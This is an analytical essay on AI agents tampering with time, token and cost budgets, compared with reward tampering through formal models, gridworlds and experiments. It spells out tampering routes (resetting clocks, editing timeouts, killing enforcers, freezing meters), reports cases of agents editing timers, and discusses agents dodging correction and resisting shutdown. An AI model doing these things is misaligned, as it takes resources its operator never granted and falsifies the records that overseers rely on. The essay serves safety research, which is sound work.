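# Tampering with timers, timeouts and budget counters by AI agents, compared with reward tampering

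## What is a budget on an AI agent, and what counts as tampering with it?

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task through a series of actions. It runs a command, edits a file or searches the web, then reads the result and chooses the next action. The agent's budget is the amount of time, tokens, steps or money it may use on the task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and a step is one round of choosing an action, taking it and reading the result. In budget tampering, the agent interferes with the system that tracks or enforces the budget, so that it uses more than its operator granted or the records show less than it used. AI safety researchers have written for longer about a related problem, reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that scores it.

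Some tasks have a clear end, such as converting a spreadsheet into another file format. But an agent asked to make a program faster can always try another change, and although the gains will probably shrink, it rarely has proof that no better version exists. Fortune (2026) described a set-up of this sort, which the analyst Janakiram MSV had named "the Karpathy Loop" after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent may modify only one file, it has one measurable quantity to improve, and each experiment runs for a fixed time. A goal like this doesn't specify when to stop improving the number, so the designer has to set a stopping point.

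There are also practical reasons for a limit. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* is a guide to Inspect, the software the British government's AI Security Institute uses to test models. It warns that an agent may get stuck on a task it can't realistically complete, or start a command that hangs indefinitely, so it recommends limiting some combination of time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial for developers on Anthropic's platform, focuses on spending. It says an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost", and a research task can go on to read another hundred web pages before anyone checks.

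Limits are also part of a safety argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than as a single agent with far-reaching goals of its own. A definition on LessWrong, a forum much used in AI safety, describes a service in his sense as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler's favourite example is translation, where the task ends once the system has turned the input text into output text, however much the system knows about the world.

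The philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularised the worry that agents with very different final goals might converge on the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. Drexler replied that this worry depends on goals that concern the future at large. For a task of bounded scope and duration, a long campaign to gather resources would waste resources and bring no net benefit. If developers also count resource use as a cost when they optimise the system, the optimisation will tend to remove planning and activity unrelated to the task. On this view, stronger optimisation can make a system narrower and safer, much as designing a car for racing makes it unable to carry a busload of passengers.

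Drexler also recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess can give a system a use for every resource within reach, as material for more chess-playing machinery. A task therefore needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow subject. A translation task ends when the sentence is translated, but a fifteen-minute limit is a number stored on a computer, and it works only as long as the clock is accurate and some process enforces the limit.

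### Meter, limit and enforcer

A budget has three parts that an agent could interfere with. The meter measures use, and can be a clock, a token counter, a step counter or a cost log. The limit is the number at which the budget runs out, such as a timeout value in a configuration file. The enforcer is the process that stops the run when the meter reaches the limit.

Working software has all of these. Inspect automatically records token use for every model. The person who sets up the test chooses a limit, which is 500K tokens in one of the guide's examples. Whenever the agent calls the model, a check compares the count with the limit and ends the run if the count is too high. Docker's *Budget*, documentation for a tool that runs agents, describes much the same arrangement for money, tokens and working time. A display shows how much the agent has used during the run, and the run stops with a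 message naming the limit it crossed.

In practice, a counter can keep working while its enforcer is off. Inspect gives programmers one command that suppresses the check on the innermost token limit, and another that turns off both counting and checking for every token limit in force. A test designer might use the second command, as part of ordinary administration, so that a summary the designer wanted anyway doesn't use up many of the agent's tokens.

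Suppose an agent has one hour to speed up a program, and can change the machine's clock, configuration files and running processes. It could set the system clock back by forty minutes. The limit would still be one hour and the process that enforces it would still work, but the agent would get a hundred minutes. It could instead change the timeout in the configuration file from 3,600 seconds to 36,000, which would give it ten hours even with an accurate clock and working enforcement. Or it could kill the process that enforces the limit, so that nothing stops it when the hour ends.

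After the clock reset, a log that relies on that clock will show one hour even though the agent ran for longer. After either of the other two acts, the log may still be accurate, in which case an auditor who reads it will see the overrun. Budget tampering should therefore be defined as changing the meter, the limit or the enforcer so that the agent uses more than its operator granted, *or* so that the record shows less than the agent used. Under this definition, an agent that deletes entries from a cost log has tampered even if it stayed within its budget.

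The definition covers what the agent did, regardless of its motive. An agent might raise a timeout because it has worked out that more time would improve its result, or because it took the timeout for another bug in a program it had been told to fix. In the best-known recorded case, an automated research system called the AI Scientist edited a timeout, and its motive is much harder to establish than the edit itself.

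### Gaming the score and tampering with it

The vocabulary for the comparison comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a program receives a numerical score, the reward, and learns to act so as to get more of it. Rewards are hard to write well. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat-racing agent received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, so it circled, hitting the same blocks, and never finished the race. Both agents exploited a flawed scoring rule without altering it.

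*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence by an agent on its reward process. This process includes the reward function, typically a program that turns information about the world into a number, and the mechanism that feeds it that information. It may also include a way for the user to update the function. Tampering can affect the function itself or its inputs. The definition excludes gaming. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter explain in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that a gaming agent exploits a misspecified reward function, while a tampering agent changes the function. Their example is a bug in some Super Mario environments that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves in the game. An agent could in principle use this bug to redefine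 the score.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares reward tampering to hacking into an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's own salary. In a contrived experiment, Anthropic trained a language model on a sequence of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, then gave it access to a version of its own code. The model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, without having been trained to do so. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to in 100,000 trials. The researchers had told the models that they were in training and had deliberately rewarded dishonesty during training, so these figures are not an estimate of how often models in ordinary use would do this.

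*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists four places where an agent can tamper with its reward: the human feedback that trains a learned reward function, the observations that go into it, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the result. Much of a budget maps onto this list. A meter resembles the observations because it reports on the state of the world, and a limit resembles a constant in the code. The enforcer fits less well, because a reward process returns a number and does not itself stop anything. The same paper gives different remedies for gaming and tampering. Gaming calls for a more accurate reward function. Even a perfectly accurate function does not help if the agent can overwrite it, so tampering may call for stronger protection of the software and hardware that compute the reward.

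The literature uses "reward tampering", "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" inconsistently. Krakovna and colleagues count reward tampering as one part of the specification gaming problem, and Anthropic calls it a more troubling form of specification gaming. Among recent papers on language-model agents, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats specification gaming as the general failure and reward hacking as a close relative that exploits the reward signal or the evaluation mechanism, such as a set of software tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses the two terms as synonyms. For budgets, the narrower usage of Everitt and colleagues is the most helpful because it depends on whether the agent changed the mechanism, which can often be checked. In the test environment of *Countdown-Code*, for example, the agent hacks by altering a file, so comparing versions of the file is enough to detect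 it.

The distinction between gaming and tampering also applies to budgets. Inspect has a meter for "working time", which subtracts the periods an agent spends waiting, for instance for a person to approve an action. Background processes that run during a wait aren't counted. An agent could game this budget by scheduling its heavy computation for those periods, without altering the meter, the limit or the enforcer. The designer would need a better meter to prevent this, since restricting access to the existing one would have no effect.

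### Overruns that are not tampering

An agent can also exceed its budget by accident. UK AISI warns that, because of the gap in the working-time meter, a run can last much longer than its working limit. It advises adding a second limit on clock time. In one example, the working limit is ten minutes and the clock limit is thirty. The software also checks working time only at certain points, such as when the agent calls the model, so a run can pass the limit between two checks. A long run is therefore poor evidence of tampering. Showing tampering requires evidence of a change to part of the budget and of some link between that change and the agent.

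Some budgets have a meter and a limit but nothing that enforces the limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents an "advisory" token budget, shown to the model as a running countdown that it can use to set priorities and finish in good order. OpenRouter's *TaskBudget*, which documents a similar setting for developers, states that the setting "does not enforce a hard cap". An agent that runs past zero may have disobeyed or simply misjudged how long the work would take, and its operator may fairly be annoyed, but the agent has not tampered with anything.

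The last case that resembles tampering is an agent asking for a larger budget and getting it. On the platform that Avilla describes, a session pauses when its spending reaches the cap, and the developer can then raise, lower or remove the cap. If the agent reports good progress and the developer raises the cap, the stored number changes just as it would after tampering, but someone with the authority to change it has done so. To tell the two cases apart, one has to know who made the change and with what permission, which the configuration file alone will not show. The permission itself is unclear when an operator has given an agent broad access to its own settings without saying whether that includes the budget. A false progress report is also hard to classify. The agent would have touched no part of the budget, but it would have corrupted the judgement on which the limit depends, and Everitt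 and colleagues count improper influence on the feedback that trains a reward function as tampering.

Apart from these cases, budget tampering and reward tampering look similar. In both, an agent interferes with a mechanism that its designer assumed it would leave alone. But a reward maximiser can gain immediately by rewriting its reward function, because reward is what it maximises, and the formal work on reward tampering starts from this incentive. An agent usually doesn't maximise a clock reading. Gaining forty minutes by tampering with the clock helps only if the agent can use the time to write a faster program. Does an agent that maximises quality under a budget have the same reason to corrupt its meter as a reward maximiser has to corrupt its reward?

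## Why would a reward maximiser corrupt its own reward?

A standard reinforcement learning agent aims only to maximise its reward, so it may gain by tampering with the system that issues the reward. Everitt and colleagues built a formal model to work out which agents have this incentive.

The model builds on the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an agent acting over time. At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of earlier history. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent chooses actions to maximise the expected sum of these numbers.

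Everitt and colleagues model the reward function as part of the world, where the agent can alter it, rather than outside the world, as is usual. They write the reward at time t as R(Sₜ; θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and θₜ is the reward function's settings. The settings can change during the run, either because the user corrects them or because the agent interferes. The agent's *observed* reward is the reward the function gives under its current settings. Its *intended* reward is what a correct function would have given in the same state. A standard agent maximises the observed reward, and the intended reward doesn't affect its choices unless the two happen to agree.

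### Reading incentives off a diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw the problem as a causal influence diagram to find out where an agent has a reason to interfere. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. In a diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward. When the reward function can change, there are two such paths. The agent can change the state of the world by pushing a diamond to the right place, or it can change how much reward the function gives for diamonds. Either act can increase the total reward that the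 agent maximises, but only moving the diamond benefits the user.

If the diagram has no path through an event, the agent has no instrumental goal to cause it. A path does not prove that the agent has such a goal, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another. For example, if a reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the diagram would still have a path through the function's settings, but the agent would gain nothing by changing them. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper.

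### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the user wants only diamonds there. At each step the agent receives

reward = θ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area)

Each θ is either +1 or −1. The correct settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the run starts with a mistaken function that rewards rocks instead. Two squares on the board are switches, and each flips one of the settings when the agent steps on it. If the agent passes over the user's square, both settings become correct. The designers assume the agent won't walk around the user to escape correction and won't step on the switches. Doing either counts as tampering.

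On a board with one diamond and one rock, the agent does best by delivering only the rock under the mistaken settings and only the diamond under the correct ones, earning 1 per step in either case. But it earns 2 per step if it sets both values to +1 and delivers both objects, so an optimal standard agent does that. By the user's standard, the result is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as an empty goal area.

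In the mathematics of an ordinary decision process, the two switches are like any other part of the environment. The same board could be a puzzle in which the goal is to flip them. Stepping on them is tampering only because the designers regard those squares as part of the reward function, so the model must include the designers' intentions as an input.

### Planning by the present reward function

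Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. Everitt and colleagues call it current-reward-function optimisation. At step k, a standard agent chooses its action to maximise the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; θₘ)

where m is the last step of the run. An agent with Schmidhuber's design maximises the expected value of

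R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; θₖ)

The standard and redesigned agents differ only in the subscript on θ, the settings of the reward function. The standard agent scores each future state by the settings that will hold when it reaches that state, so it gains by making them more generous. The redesigned agent scores every future state by its current settings, so making the function more generous later adds nothing to its total.

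However, the agent plans again at every step, so if its settings change, it will start working towards something else. It may spend several steps bringing rocks to the goal area and several more taking them away. Economists and computer scientists call this time-inconsistency. The redesigned agent's behaviour on the board depends on whether its planning takes this into account.

If the agent judges the future by its present reward function, it can foresee that it would stop gathering rocks after meeting the user, which would be a loss by that function. So it walks around the user, leaves the switches alone and keeps gathering rocks. It has no incentive to adopt a more generous function, but it protects the mistaken one by avoiding the user, which is itself a form of tampering. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would tend to preserve their goals in this way.

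Now suppose the agent plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions. It sets off to gather rocks. The user's square is on its direct route and it has no reason to make a detour, so the user corrects the reward function. The agent then makes a new plan and gathers diamonds, as its designers intended. This result depends partly on the layout of the board, because the agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction. If the user had been in a far corner, the agent would have kept gathering rocks.

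Indifference of this kind has another drawback. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016), which found that self-modification is harmless when an agent judges the future by its current utility function, but that an "ignorant" agent runs a risk through indifference. An agent that doesn't resist corrections to its utility function also doesn't protect that function from accidents. For Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. Developers may make this choice unintentionally when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of the SARSA algorithm may naturally take the effects of a changing function into account, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

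The most important assumption behind these results is that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other agents could read the function, for instance, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. A timeout value is not private, because it determines when the run stops.

The reward for a state must also depend only on that state, not on what the reward function has become by then. For the agent that foresees its own change, the settings must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter them just to learn from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues admit that many real situations won't fully satisfy these assumptions, and recommend judging case by case how much the failure matters.

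They also describe agents that can plan for corrections without resisting them. A "direct learning" agent treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. On the board, it goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's correction is trustworthy. But the designer has to specify in advance how feedback relates to what the user wants, and an agent with a strong incentive to learn what the user wants might interrogate the user by force. A "counterfactual" agent works out what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then maximises that function. Both designs can need a lot of computation.

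### Deceiving the reward function

An agent can also feed its reward function false information without changing the function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another version of the gridworld, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. Planning with the present reward function doesn't prevent this, because that function counts the pictures as diamonds.

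Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an extreme case, the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. A reward maximiser receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 for ever. It will do this even if it isn't certain that the box exists. Ring and Orseau calculate that an agent expecting an average reward of r without the box will use it, at the latest, once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent expecting half the maximum reward would switch by the time it was two-thirds sure.

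Ring and Orseau compared this agent with others that pursued a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge. The goal-seeker used the box to fake the observations that count as success, and the prediction-seeker used it to make its own future easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeker had a lasting reason to avoid it, since an agent can't learn anything about the world from observations it wrote itself. The problem therefore extends beyond reward maximisers. The goal-seeker failed too because they defined its goal in terms of what it would observe, not what was true.

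*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives conditions under which an agent must earn more by manipulating its reward than by working honestly, which a causal influence diagram can't show. ("Wireheading" is an older name for an agent's manipulation of its own reward, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains.) Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, that some manipulation is available in every state and always earns 1, and that honest work earns at most r per step, with r below 1. Suppose also that the agent multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step of delay, where γ is less than 1. Manipulating at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). One honest step, followed by the best possible future, is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating at every step is therefore worth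 at least 1 − r more, which is always positive. If honest work earns at most 0.8, for example, the agent loses at least 0.2 with each honest step.

The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions, namely that manipulation always succeeds, takes no effort and never leads anyone to switch the agent off. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function may also need them to navigate, in which case corrupting them would hinder the agent itself. The incentive to corrupt them is stronger when the reward function has a separate sensor.

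The most promising remedy in their account is Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has just stuck a picture of a diamond on its lens has the information to know that the diamond is fake, so a reward function based on its beliefs would give no reward for it. This works only if the function can interpret the beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are the internal state of a neural network.

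### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

The agents discussed so far work out which action will bring the most reward. Training may not produce agents like that. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that it generally does not, at least for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

In Turner's example, someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a trash can. The robot's computations at that moment probably concern trash and cans, so the button strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but its training has never strengthened thoughts about getting the button pressed, so it would have no clear reason to seize it. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task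 to completing the task without reward. The standard agent on the board of rocks and diamonds would meet this definition, but Turner's robot would not.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. If a robot gets reward only when the trash is in the can, training selects as strongly for caring about trash as for aiming at reward. Turner adds that an intelligent robot that cared about trash would deliberately avoid the reward button, because pressing it would turn the robot into something that no longer cared about trash.

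In this last argument, Turner's robot resembles the agent that walked around the user to protect its function. It also has the same drawback, because a robot that protects its values from the button has a similar reason to protect them from its owners. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes in a footnote, thinks such an AI would probably want control of the button to protect its values, and he calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

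I find no proof in the essay that reward optimisers can't arise, and Turner doesn't claim one.

The argument is harder to make for language models, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In a later post, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner accepts that reinforcement learning could strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider direct reward optimisation more likely, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

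The post cites Anthropic's experiment, in which a model rarely rewrote its reward function, as evidence for this view. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that, in the same experiment, neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training for harmlessness eliminated the tampering. Neither the rarity of the tampering nor its persistence shows what the model was aiming at.

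However, training can produce behaviour that corrupts a score whether or not the agent cares about the score. Africa and Ting tested this with two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one version, each model answered a question and then graded its own answer, and the grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an external check. When Llama wrote summaries and set its own reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, both were about 0.20.

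Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 when they had no effect on the reward and by about 0.92 when they set it, so control over the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so. The models did not always give up on the task. Mistral still got about three-quarters of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Turner's argument covers. Their result doesn't refute Turner, because the models had to state a grade in every round, and high grades were bound to come up during training and be reinforced. Turner had advised keeping the button away from an AI until it can foresee what pressing it would do, but these models had the button from the start. The experiment does show that a designer can't rely on a model's indifference to reward if the model's ordinary output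 sets the reward.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested larger models on text versions of some older gridworlds. In one, the agent receives reward for tomatoes that look watered, and can reach a square that makes all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini's observed reward averaged 13.26, but its hidden score, based on the true state of the tomatoes, was only 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward, so a model could have ended up on that square without planning to deceive.

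Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, and the gap between observed and hidden reward widened. But they did not train on the tomato game. The gap came from games such as Boat Race, where an agent can score by stepping back and forth over one square. This is gaming the reward, not tampering with it, so the result is better evidence that training rewards shortcuts than that it rewards tampering.

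One commenter on Turner's later post suggests that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what training rewarded than to what people intended, which can include interfering with test code. Another brings up a model that overwrote a timer when told to make a program fast, and someone replies that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera. On that reading, the model tampered with an input whatever its motive. The motive matters more when the clock isn't used to compute the score, because an agent that cares only about doing its task well may still have a reason to give itself more time, even though it has no reason to press a reward button.

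## Does an agent that maximises quality under a budget have the same reason?

If the meter's reading goes into the score, an agent that maximises its score has the same reason to falsify the reading that the standard agent had for stepping on the switches on the board of rocks and diamonds. If the reading only determines when the run ends, the agent may still gain by changing it, but the gain comes from doing more work.

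Everitt and colleagues model runs of a fixed length, but say their arguments don't depend strongly on the length being fixed. Their model as written doesn't cover an agent that changes its own deadline, so applying it to budgets requires some reasoning that isn't in their paper. Their test for an instrumental goal still applies unchanged.

### Where the reading goes

In the simplest case, elapsed time is the score. A designer who wants a fast program might reward the agent according to how quickly its program runs. Reinforcement learning researchers call such problems minimum-time tasks. A classic example is Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses a point for every time step.

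Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the input to its reward function when it changes how the function's observations relate to the facts of the task, beyond the variation the designers intended. A computer clock that drifts by a few milliseconds is presumably within that range, but one that the agent has set back is outside it. So when elapsed time is the score, falsifying the clock is reward tampering by their definition.

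A designer may instead want good work but also want to discourage waste. One way to do this is a metered charge, which subtracts the cost of the resources from the score:

reward = quality of the work − price × meter reading

When the reward function includes a penalty for each unit of resource use, an agent could tamper with either the size of that penalty or the meter reading. The penalty's size is one of the reward function's settings, so lowering it is tampering with the function, while falsifying the reading is tampering with the function's input. Drexler's suggestion that developers count resource use against an agent amounts to such a penalty, and it makes the meter part of the reward.

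With a hard cutoff, the score is the quality of whatever the agent has produced when the run ends. The reading isn't part of the score and matters only because the enforcer compares it with the limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) offers a way to model this mathematically. Reaching the limit counts as a move into a terminal state, where the agent can do nothing more, and the time remaining is part of the state of the world.

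Adding such a terminal state to Everitt and colleagues' model creates a new path in the diagram, from the agent's action to the counter, then to a longer run, better work and reward. An agent that can reach the counter and could use the extra time passes their test for an instrumental goal. But the reward function still works correctly, since it gives a better program a better score. The agent has earned its reward but broken a constraint on how it was supposed to earn it, which is closer to taking extra resources than to faking a result.

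Hiding the clock from the agent would not remove this incentive. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent that can't see the remaining time can't distinguish states that differ only in how much time is left, so the end of the run appears random to it. Such an agent couldn't plan to reset a counter at the last minute, but it would still gain from anything that made the run less likely to end.

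Finally, the budget may be only an instruction. An operator writes "spend no more than an hour on this", but nothing measures or enforces the hour. An agent that cares only about quality will keep working past the hour without needing to tamper with anything. It has a reason to falsify a record of its time only if somebody will read the record and act on it. For example, if a reviewer marks down slow work, the recorded time affects the agent's score, and the instruction becomes a kind of metered charge.

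Some time limits divide an agent's practice into separate attempts without rationing the total, as is common in minimum-time tasks. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an experiment counting how often an untrained agent reached its goal within 20,000 steps under different limits. The choice of limit substantially affected the count, and higher counts went with better performance after training. The paper recommends treating the limit as "a tunable solution parameter that a learning system can tweak". A system that followed this advice would be changing its own time limit with its designers' permission. In the experiment, the agent had 20,000 steps in total whatever the limit, so changing the limit gave it no extra practice.

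### A worked example

Suppose that the quality of an agent's work after t hours is

100 × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)

In this invented example, each hour closes half of the remaining gap to a perfect score of 100, so the agent reaches 50 after one hour, 75 after two and 87.5 after three. The relevant property is that more time always helps, but each extra hour helps less than the one before.

Now suppose there is a hard cutoff at B hours. An honest agent works until the cutoff. An agent that removes the cutoff can get as close to 100 as it likes but never beyond, so it gains at most 100 × 2⁻ᴮ points. Suppose also that the agent expects to lose 5 points by tampering, perhaps because the operator might notice and penalise it.

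| Cutoff | Honest score | Most that removing the cutoff can add | After the 5-point cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 | 50 | +45 |
| 2 hours | 75 | 25 | +20 |
| 3 hours | 87.5 | 12.5 | +7.5 |
| 4 hours | 93.75 | 6.25 | +1.25 |
| 5 hours | 96.875 | 3.125 | −1.875 |

Tampering can leave the agent better off only if the cutoff is below about 4.3 hours. This is an upper bound, because the agent would need unlimited time to collect the full gain. With a one-hour cutoff, the agent recovers the 5 points after about nine extra minutes, but with a four-hour cutoff it needs more than 2.3 extra hours.

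Generous limits solve the problem in the table only because the loss from tampering stays at 5 points while the gain shrinks. Suppose nobody penalises the agent, and it loses only the six minutes an attempt takes. A successful attempt gives the agent all the time it wants, so those six minutes matter only if the attempt fails. With a one-hour cutoff, the agent risks losing 3.6 points for a possible gain of 50. With a five-hour cutoff, it risks 0.22 for a possible gain of 3.1. The ratio is about 1 to 14 in both cases, because the value of lost time falls just as fast as the value of extra time. The attempt is therefore worth making if its chance of success is above about 7%, whether the cutoff is one hour or ten. A generous limit deters this agent only when combined with some loss that doesn't shrink along with the gain.

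Next, replace the cutoff with a metered charge of 10 points per hour. The agent's score is now

100 × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ) − 10t

An honest agent works until another minute would add less to the quality score than to the charge. It stops after about 2.79 hours, when quality is 85.6 and the charge is 27.9, for a net score of about 57.6. If the agent freezes the meter at zero from the start, it incurs no charge and has no reason to stop, so its score approaches 100, a gain of up to 42.4 points. An agent that removed a hard cutoff at the same 2.79 hours would gain at most 14.4 points.

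The difference between these two gains is 27.9 points, which is the charge that the agent avoided. An agent could gain these points without any extra work if it stopped after 2.79 hours, as an honest agent would, but reported a reading of zero. If the meter accepts negative numbers, the gain is unlimited, since a reading of minus 100 hours would add 1,000 points. Tampering with a hard cutoff can't raise the score above 100, because the work can't be better than perfect.

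The charge also gives the agent less reason to move the cutoff. If the designer imposes both the charge and a four-hour cutoff, an honest agent stops at 2.79 hours and would not benefit from a later cutoff. So a designer who adds a charge to discourage overruns may succeed, but also give the agent a stronger reason to corrupt the meter than it previously had to move the cutoff.

### Tasks that pass or fail

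Some work scores zero until it is finished. Suppose such a task takes 2.2 hours and the cutoff is two hours. Another 12 minutes would raise the score from 0 to 100. On the smooth curve, the same 12 minutes after a two-hour run would add only 3.2 points, less than the 5 points the agent loses by tampering.

The agent can have a reason to tamper even if it doesn't know how close it is to finishing. If tampering loses the agent 5 points and success earns it 100, tampering is worthwhile whenever the extra time gives it more than a 5% chance of finishing. A generous limit doesn't remove this incentive by itself. A task that needs 8.2 hours under an eight-hour limit creates the same incentive as one that needs 2.2 hours under a two-hour limit, because the incentive depends on whether the agent expects to finish soon after the limit. This agent gains nothing from extra time once it has succeeded,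 so it would want one extension and then no more.

Much of the work people give to software agents either succeeds or fails, such as writing a program that must pass its tests. An operator who sets the time limit slightly above the usual time for the job will sometimes stop an agent that was almost done. A small change to the timeout helps the agent most in those runs.

### Who pays for the extra hours?

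The agent that set both switches to +1 received 2 points per step for a result that was worthless to its user. An agent that extends a two-hour run to six hours, by contrast, delivers a better program, with a quality of 98.4 instead of 75. Someone who inspected only the finished program would find nothing wrong with it.

But the four additional hours mean a larger bill or a longer wait for the machine for somebody. Suppose each hour is as bad for the operator as losing 10 points of quality. The operator then gains 23.4 points but loses the equivalent of 40, and is 16.6 points worse off. If an hour is only as bad as losing 2 points, the operator is 15.4 points better off and would probably have agreed to the extension if the agent had asked.

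The agent can't use its score to tell these situations apart, because the score doesn't include the value of the operator's time. The agent's only evidence of that value is the limit. Whoever chose two hours presumably had some idea of what the time was worth to them. A limit is a crude way to express this, and sometimes the number will be badly chosen, but an agent that overwrites it still discards the only evidence it had.

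### Planning by the present reward function

An agent that judges every future state by its current reward function gains nothing by changing that function to give higher rewards. Does the same reasoning remove the incentive to tamper with a budget?

The redesign helps with one form of tampering under a metered charge. If the charge is 10 points per hour now, the agent evaluates all its future hours at 10 points, so cutting tomorrow's charge to zero doesn't improve its plans. An agent that foresees its own changes of mind would even protect the charge, because a later self without it would work longer than is optimal under the present function. The redesign doesn't help with false meter readings. The present function uses whatever reading the meter gives, so a frozen meter looks just as good to the redesigned agent as to the standard one.

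The redesign doesn't help with a hard cutoff, because removing a two-hour limit leaves the agent's reward function unchanged. The standard agent and the redesigned agent both use that function to compare 75 points for stopping on time with nearly 100 for carrying on, so both favour carrying on. In the model's notation, the redesign fixes θ, the settings of the reward function, but the counter and the limit belong to S, the state of the world. Changing them leads to a future that the present reward function scores higher because the work in it is better.

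The remedy doesn't apply to a limit that is part of the world. Treating the limit as one of the reward function's settings doesn't solve this, because the guarantee for the redesigned agent requires those settings to be private, and a timeout value is not.

Hibbard's proposal to base rewards on the agent's beliefs has a similar problem. In principle, it works well for a metered charge. An agent that has frozen its meter after one hour and worked for six believes that it has worked for six, so a reward function that could read its beliefs would charge it for six. With a hard cutoff, the agent correctly believes that its program has improved. The reward already reflects the program's real quality, so basing it on the agent's beliefs would correct nothing.

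Everitt and colleagues set out to show when an agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its *reward*, and they explicitly leave side effects for later work, so none of this is a failure by their own standards.

### Time as a resource

The distinction between faking a score and wanting more time to earn it predates this literature. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, uses the example of a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. A robot whose goal is to maximise that count can increase it directly without playing chess, but a robot whose goal is to win actual games has no reason to do this, because the count has no value to it in itself.

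But Omohundro doesn't think the robot with the better goal is safe. It will still resist being switched off, since it can't win games when it is off. It will also try to acquire the basic resources the talk lists, "space, time, free energy and matter", because more of them helps with almost any goal.

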